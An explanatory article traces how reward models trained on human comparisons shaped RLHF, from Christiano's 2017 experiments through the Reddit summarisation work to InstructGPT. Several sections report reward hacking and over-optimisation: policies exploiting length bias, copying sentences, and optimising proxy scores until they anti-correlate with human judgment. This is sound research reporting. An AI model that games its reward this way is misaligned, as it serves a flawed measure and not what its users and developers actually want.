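# How Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences Made Language Models More Capable

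## How human comparisons become a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model. Developers train it on human judgments so that it gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer, then use those scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, did much of the early work on it, largely for safety reasons. It also made language models much more useful, first at summarising text and later at following instructions of almost any kind. People still dispute whether this improvement was a harm done by safety research or part of its success. The answer depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "more capable" means.

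### Imitating text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, so as to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens).

Pretraining alone produces a base model with a wide range of skills. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and summarise without specific training for any of these tasks.

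The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts its training text, regardless of that text's quality. Internet text contains insults, falsehoods and private data, and a model that reproduces them in the right places has a lower loss than one that does not. For this reason, Korbak calls the objective misaligned with human preferences. A web page that opens with a question may also continue with five more, so a base model that responds to a user's question with more questions is doing what it was trained to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

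The obvious fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and developers train the model further to imitate them. This helps, and RLHF usually begins with it, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave several reasons why a model trained to match human summaries may not write good ones. The loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice of a synonym. The model also learns to imitate the poor examples in the data as well as the good ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use, so it can gradually move into situations the examples never covered.

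Imitation may still teach a model to be truthful or safe. However, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that imitation does not optimise these qualities directly, so it depends on the examples showing them often enough. Someone must also be able to write those examples. RLHF makes use of the fact that judging an answer often takes less skill than writing one.

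### From comparisons to a score

Developers first sample two or more outputs from a model for the same prompt and ask a person which is best. They could ask for a score out of ten instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks.

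The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. Since the copy already has the language model's grasp of text, the comparisons only need to teach it what people favour. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a person picks one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Elo ratings in chess work on a similar principle: the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, the loss for one comparison is

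loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the summary that a labeller chose and 0.2 to the one she rejected. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model gave her choice a probability of 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. Had she chosen the other summary, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of comparisons, which widens the gap between scores where the model favoured the chosen summary only weakly, and narrows or reverses it where the model favoured the rejected one.

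The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. The score predicts what a particular group of people, working under particular instructions, would pick, and doesn't directly measure truth or quality.

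### Training the policy

The language model being trained is now called the policy. It produces an output, the reward model scores that output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In most of the early work, this algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model scores only the complete output. To estimate how much each token contributed to the score, developers train another network, the value function, to predict the final score from a partial output. PPO then makes tokens more probable if they lead to a better result than predicted and less probable if they lead to a worse one. It is called "proximal" because it restrains how far each update moves these probabilities. The policy learns from its own attempts at this stage, so the quality of the human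 examples no longer limits how good it can become.

Left at that, the policy would soon find the reward model's mistakes. A reward model has seen only a limited range of outputs, and outside that range its scores may be worthless. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reward becomes

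R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the summary that scored 1.2, and suppose that training has made it twenty times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.30 and the reward falls to 0.90; with β at 0.03 the penalty is only 0.09 and the reward is 1.11. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used these two values of β, the larger for summaries of news articles and the smaller for summaries of Reddit posts.

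Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. When the penalty was too weak, they saw over-optimisation, in which the predicted score kept rising while people's actual preference for the outputs fell.

For a given reward one can also write down the best policy that the penalty allows:

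π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check how close their runs came to the optimum. It multiplies each output's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the output's score. At β = 1, an extra point of score multiplies an output's relative probability by 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000. The formula alone does not settle whether RLHF only brings out what a model could already do. An output that the starting model could never produce stays at zero probability whatever its score, but factors this large can make an output routine even if it was once so rare that nobody would ever have seen it.

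A reward model can be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs from an unchanged model, score them all with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. If the model writes a good answer once in twenty attempts, sixteen samples contain at least one good answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent, though a good answer must still get the highest score to be chosen. The method is simple, but it requires generating n answers for every one delivered, and it cannot make any output more than n times as probable as before. In one set of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues held the policy at a KL divergence of 6 (in natural-log units) from its starting point, and best-of-n would need at least 400 samples per answer to move that far.

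RLHF is still the dominant method for alignment, according to a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that also covers the main alternatives. Direct preference optimisation fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Verifiable rewards, which developers use mostly for mathematics and code, replace the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests.

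### Origins, 2017 to 2019

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human rankings on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. With 700 comparisons, the system did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system matched or beat ordinary training on some of them, but it never got past the first level of *Qbert*.

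More tellingly, the researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a scoring rule. A person could recognise a backflip without being able to do one or write a formula for it.

Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from human comparisons because, they argued, a hand-written reward function often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the people who wrote it. They connected this problem with wider worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and said that communicating "our actual objectives" to such systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. Their own experiments showed that a learned reward can also go wrong. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent playing *Pong* sometimes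 learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the technique into a research programme for answering the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They proposed using a reward model to learn what to achieve and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, they noted, people can train agents to do things that people could not do themselves. This claim seems to concern capability as well as alignment, because an agent that can learn a user's intention without a demonstration can also outperform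 the user. Leike and colleagues did not promise success, and they wrote that the greatest weakness of the approach might be that agents can game an imperfect reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, then applied the method to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. They described reward learning for language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The method needed little data to adjust style. Models trained on 5,000 comparisons wrote story continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

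Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels, the policy became what the researchers called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. They liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences even more. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are seldom false. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the policy's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained only by imitation. Copied sentences are also quick to check. Some of the labellers' preference was therefore reasonable, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers' idea of quality differed from the one the researchers had meant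 to teach. The policy got better at producing summaries that labellers preferred, but it is much less clear whether it got better at summarising.

### What counts as a capability gain

The same experiment shows that measures of improvement can diverge widely. On news articles, the policy scored 28.7 on ROUGE, an automatic measure of the overlap in wording between a summary and a human reference, while the imitation-trained model scored 31.1. Yet labellers preferred the policy's summaries 80 per cent of the time. The claim that reward models made language models more capable could mean at least three different things.

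One meaning of "more capable" is that people prefer the model's outputs. Researchers measure this by showing judges two answers side by side and counting how often each wins. The result depends on who the judges are, what instructions they have and which prompts they see. Training with a reward model pushes the language model towards answers that win this kind of comparison.

Another sense of "more capable" is scoring higher on tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, reading comprehension or programming tasks. Korbak uses "capability" in this sense, to mean performance on a task of human interest as measured by a benchmark. When a test has fixed right answers, a pleasing manner doesn't raise the score. But the score can still rise because the model has started answering in the required format, even if it is no better at solving the problems.

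The last is commercial usefulness, or whether people choose a system for real work and pay for it. This depends on price, speed and the interface as well as the model, so benchmarks can be a poor guide to it. Ouyang and colleagues found that public language datasets did not reflect how customers used their models. Their InstructGPT models followed instructions far better than GPT-3. A base model that learns to answer a question, rather than continue it with more questions, may become far easier to sell without gaining any new knowledge.

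### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model aligned. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leike and colleagues had already raised the concern in their programme, which required that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than others, to remove the incentive to build unaligned ones. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where alignment is often discussed, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while at the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance.

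The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* distinguishes between worse performance than an unaligned baseline, the expense of development, and the delay before release. As a small-scale example of the expense, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons in their Atari experiments cost about $36 in labour, compared with about $25 for computing.

In experiments on language models, "alignment tax" usually has a narrower sense, the drop in capability scores after alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues use it for InstructGPT's lower results on certain public language datasets. Scores can also rise after alignment training, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls such a rise an alignment "bonus". Whether a model shows a tax or a bonus depends on the measure. Labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers even though it scored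 lower on some tests.

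## Summarising Reddit posts, 2020

The summarisers of 2019 had learned to copy, partly because the labellers' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers'. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included several of the same people, tried again with larger models, a harder dataset and much closer contact with the labellers. This time labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones, and copying did not explain the preference. It was the first strong result for a reward model on a language task. The team said it was motivated partly by a long-term worry about misalignment. They wrote that when a summariser makes up a fact, the error is easy to spot and does little harm, but that the errors of more powerful systems will probably be subtler and more serious.

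### The posts and the labellers

People who write a long post on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers kept 123,169 of about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would not understand, and posts whose summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. They chose this narrow range to minimise the effect of length on judgments of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships.

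The more usual dataset pairs news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with reference summaries, which are the short human-written "highlights" from the news sites. The team did not train on it because copying a few sentences from the article works too well, whereas on Reddit it gives poor results. Labellers rated the first three sentences of a news article above its reference summary. The team checked 20 cases in which this preference was strong and found it reasonable. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

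The 2020 team sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained on everything collected so far, whereas in 2019 the labels had come in while the policy was training. The researchers first did the task themselves, then hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training that showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest workers. Before choosing between two summaries, labellers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so the labellers had learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could,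 though it left a lot of room for personal taste.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. The summaries came from successive policies, from models trained only by imitation, and from the Reddit users themselves. The policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and each had a reward model of the same size. Each policy started as a model fine-tuned to imitate the Reddit summaries. It then generated a million summaries, which its reward model scored, and was trained on those scores with a KL penalty.

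### Better than the human summaries

The main test was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61 per cent of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's roughly 70 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller policy, trained to imitate the Reddit summaries. A perfect imitator would have scored 50 per cent, since nobody could tell its summaries from the originals.

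Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top mark for overall quality to 45 per cent of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 20 per cent for a supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the human references. The policy also scored higher on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary included. By the team's measure of copying, 46 per cent of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49 per cent.

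In one of the shorter posts, a 20-year-old man is nervous about a trip to the beach with a girl he has just met, and asks for tips. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl, the beach and the question of what to bring. The policy's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited.

Without any further training, the researchers then tried the same models on news articles. Labellers rated the results for overall quality as follows:

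| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy scored almost as high as a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were only slightly more than half as long. What it learned from Reddit therefore also applied to news. However, the first three sentences of the article still scored higher than every system in the table, and the ratings rise with summary length from the first row to the last.

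### How much of the gain was length

The same problem affects the main result. The policies had learned to write summaries close to the length limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. Whether that makes it better depends on how much the reader values brevity, so part of the policies' success might come from length rather than skill.

To estimate how much summary length affected labellers' choices, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that in this case predicted the probability that a labeller would pick one summary over another. Its inputs were the identities of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of their summaries. Setting that logarithm to zero gives a prediction for summaries of equal length. Adjusting for length in this way lowered the policies' estimated win rate against the reference summaries by about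 5 percentage points, but labellers would still prefer the larger policy's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size.

The regression assumes that extra length helps every system equally, so its estimate that length explains about a third of the gain is rough. But the team also compared the two models directly at a range of lengths, and the policy's summaries did better at each one.

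### What the reward model learned

When both summaries in a pair came from a supervised model, the larger reward model gave the higher score to the labeller's choice about 70 per cent of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference, agreed with labellers 57 per cent of the time. When both summaries came from the trained policy, the choice was harder, and agreement fell to 62 per cent for the reward model and 50 per cent, the level of chance, for ROUGE. ROUGE was therefore no use for comparing the better summaries. It was also a worse target for optimisation. When the researchers used best-of-n sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked by reward.

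To test whether the reward model responded to meaning, the researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with very small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher in 84 per cent of cases, and a second group of labellers preferred it in 86 per cent. The researchers also swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes the meaning but hardly any of the words. The reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time.

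The reward model was less reliable when an edit made the summary shorter. People preferred these edits 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored them higher than the originals only 66 per cent of the time (63 per cent by another count in the same paper). For edits that made the summary longer, the rates for the labellers and the reward model were both 89 per cent. The smaller reward model also usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even in a forum for embarrassing stories where people do not ask for advice. Many of the training posts do ask for advice, so the model had perhaps learned to treat the question as a sign of a good summary.

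The team trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, using about three times as many comparisons would improve accuracy as much as doubling the model's size.

The bias towards length has persisted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, lists style, especially length, as the most common target. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a developer's report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that favoured longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to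 exploit it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in reward models that were supposed to have no length bias. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the editing test, since longer answers may be better.

However, a policy can improve without its answers getting longer. In an experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward rescaled to discourage needless length, the average was only 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on an automatic test of chat quality rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

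### When the score stops meaning anything

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the scores became useless. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a series of policies under KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the summaries with the human references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but weaker penalties led to over-optimisation, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human judgment. One policy in this experiment reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger in the main results.

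Mapping this curve precisely would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

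They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The constant a sets how fast the gold score would rise if nothing went wrong, and b sets how quickly the gain shrinks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

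For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at the peak, where log d = a/b − 1. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, then log d = 2, so d is 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55. The gain at that point is 7.4 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.5 standard deviations of the gold score. Half of this gain would be lost at a divergence of 250, and all of it by about 400. The proxy's score would keep rising, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress.

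Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could go further before its gold score fell. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

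Gao and colleagues begin their explanation of the gold score's fall with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They think the main cause is the problem that the KL penalty exists to prevent, a drift towards outputs unlike any the reward model has seen. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Suppose instead that the proxy's score were the gold score plus random error, with the gold score and the error following bell curves of the same variance. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores would then select partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The gold score would still rise by half a point on average for every point the proxy gained, so random error of this kind cannot explain a decline.

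One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked the best of a growing number of answers. It picked "A sponge" from ten answers. It picked a description of a tornado from a hundred, with a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. It picked a definition of a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, which suggests that the gold model also had flaws. The curves show how fast a proxy's scores diverge from its gold model's, but they don't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

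### Later work on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

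Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as one that picks the best of e^K random answers. But M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers beats the average by a margin that grows only as the square root of log M. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no new information to use and only risks exploiting errors.

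Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. Log M alone fitted almost as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply. Without its fitted constants, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The tests did not use human preferences or run reinforcement learning.

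A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold score. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.5 to about 3.5. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be added together.

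Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also make matters worse. The policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data, but standard algorithms treat the reward model as fixed. The policy may then concentrate on outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce the error. In their small experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. They report that penalising the policy for steering the reward model through its training data prevented the collapse in simulations and in a language model with 1 billion parameters.

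Many newer reward models are themselves language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks policies trained against these models. When a separate gold judge scores the policies, their scores still rise early in training and fall later, a pattern that reporting only the best checkpoint would hide.

### The cost, and a sequel on books

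Reinforcement learning alone took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for most of a year, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have required the same effort to have labellers write high-quality summaries for a supervised model to imitate, but they did not run that test because it cost too much. Their supervised models imitated summaries written by Reddit users, so the gap between 61 and 43 per cent may partly reflect poor examples.

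*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) partly addressed this omission and extended the method to whole novels. Reading a novel to judge each summary would take too long, so the researchers divided each book into short passages. A model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, labellers judged a summary only against the text it was made from, and they rated its quality relative to its length so that longer summaries would not have an automatic advantage. The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, each read in full by two labellers. The best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on more than 15 per cent. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the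 human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Context was also lost between levels. For example, when a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand in a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal.

To test whether comparisons were as useful as written summaries, Wu and colleagues had the same labellers write summaries of passages and compare pairs of summaries. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons gave roughly the same quality as training on 10,000 written summaries, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison also took about a third as long as writing a summary.

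## InstructGPT, 2022: following instructions

The book summarisers of 2021 could handle a whole novel, but they could only summarise. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same method to train models that would attempt almost anything a user asked. They began with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, a service that lets outside software send text to a model and get text back. GPT-3 could do many tasks, but customers often had to write their prompts carefully to get the results they wanted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post announcing the new models, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, explained in one sentence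 that people went to the moon and sent back pictures.

### Collecting instructions

To train a model on instructions in general, OpenAI needed to know what people ask for. Customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first ones. They made up tasks, wrote instructions followed by several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on uses people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained an early model to imitate the contractors' answers and released it in early 2021. It then collected prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out this early model. It took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and tested the final models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training.

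Forty-six per cent of the prompts used for the reward model were requests for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12 per cent were open questions and 11 per cent were requests for ideas. Only 4 per cent were requests for a summary, the task of the Reddit and book projects. At least 96 per cent of the data was in English.

The three stages of training used different prompts and asked different things of the contractors:

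| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content. They agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, the same rate as the researchers in the Reddit project. While they produced training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed this order for the final evaluations, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really" cared about. The reward model therefore learned a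 slightly different standard from the one labellers used in the final evaluations.

### Learning from rankings

Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a labeller who ranks four answers supplies 6 comparisons and one who ranks nine supplies 36. The team used the same loss for each pair as in the earlier work and averaged it over all the pairs from a prompt.

These pairs overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could make up to eight updates on the same answer in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, learning the particular answers in its training data at the expense of predicting new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. This also took much less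 computation, because the model had to read each of the nine answers only once, and the 36 differences could be calculated from the nine scores.

The team trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences slightly better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. It would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. A reward model was therefore able to improve a policy 29 times its size, which fits the assumption that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

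The reward model also generalised to labellers whose preferences it had not been trained on. The team divided the labellers into five groups, trained each reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the held-out group, compared with 72.4 per cent on new comparisons from the labellers used in training.

### What each step added

Labellers compared several versions of the largest model. Plain GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts a handful of worked examples before the user's request. The supervised model did better still, and the policy trained by PPO did best. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, and the team kept the one whose answers had the highest reward score.

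Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of direct comparisons (±3 points). They preferred it to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 per cent of the time (±4) and to the supervised model 73.4 per cent of the time (±2). The Bradley–Terry model allows a rough comparison of these rates by converting them to differences in score, which are 1.7 for a win rate of 85 per cent and 0.9 for 71 per cent. By this measure, the few-shot prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without further training.

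The comparison with the supervised model comes closest to isolating the reward model's contribution, but it is not a clean test. Nine tenths of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning came from contractors, while the later stages used tens of thousands of prompts from customers. The evaluation also used customers' prompts, so some of the advantage may come from better-matched data. The contractors also put a great deal of extra work into the rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report a supervised model that received as much labour and as many customer prompts. As in the Reddit project, nobody measured what the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into writing more good answers.

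Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The team also worried that prompts written for an instruction-following model would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little when they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also did better on more specific judgments. It more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and less often missed the point of the instruction entirely. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, it invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

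This last improvement came entirely from imitating the contractors' answers, not from the reward model. OpenAI's announcement puts invented facts at 41 per cent for GPT-3, 8 per cent for the supervised models and 17 per cent for InstructGPT, the last a little below the paper's figure. InstructGPT thus invented facts about twice as often as the supervised models, and answer length may explain part of the difference. The contractors' answers averaged only 38 tokens for prompts they had written and 88 for customers' prompts, and a short answer has less room for invention. The emphasis on helpfulness in the rankings may also have encouraged fuller and riskier answers.

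### Instructions from academic datasets

Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions without human comparisons. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage, each rewritten as an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. They used the reward model to pick the best version from each run, which should, if anything, have helped these models in the comparison with InstructGPT.

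The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but worse than the supervised model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 examples. In comparisons with the supervised model, the FLAN model won 29.8 per cent of the time and the T0 model 26.8 per cent. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent.

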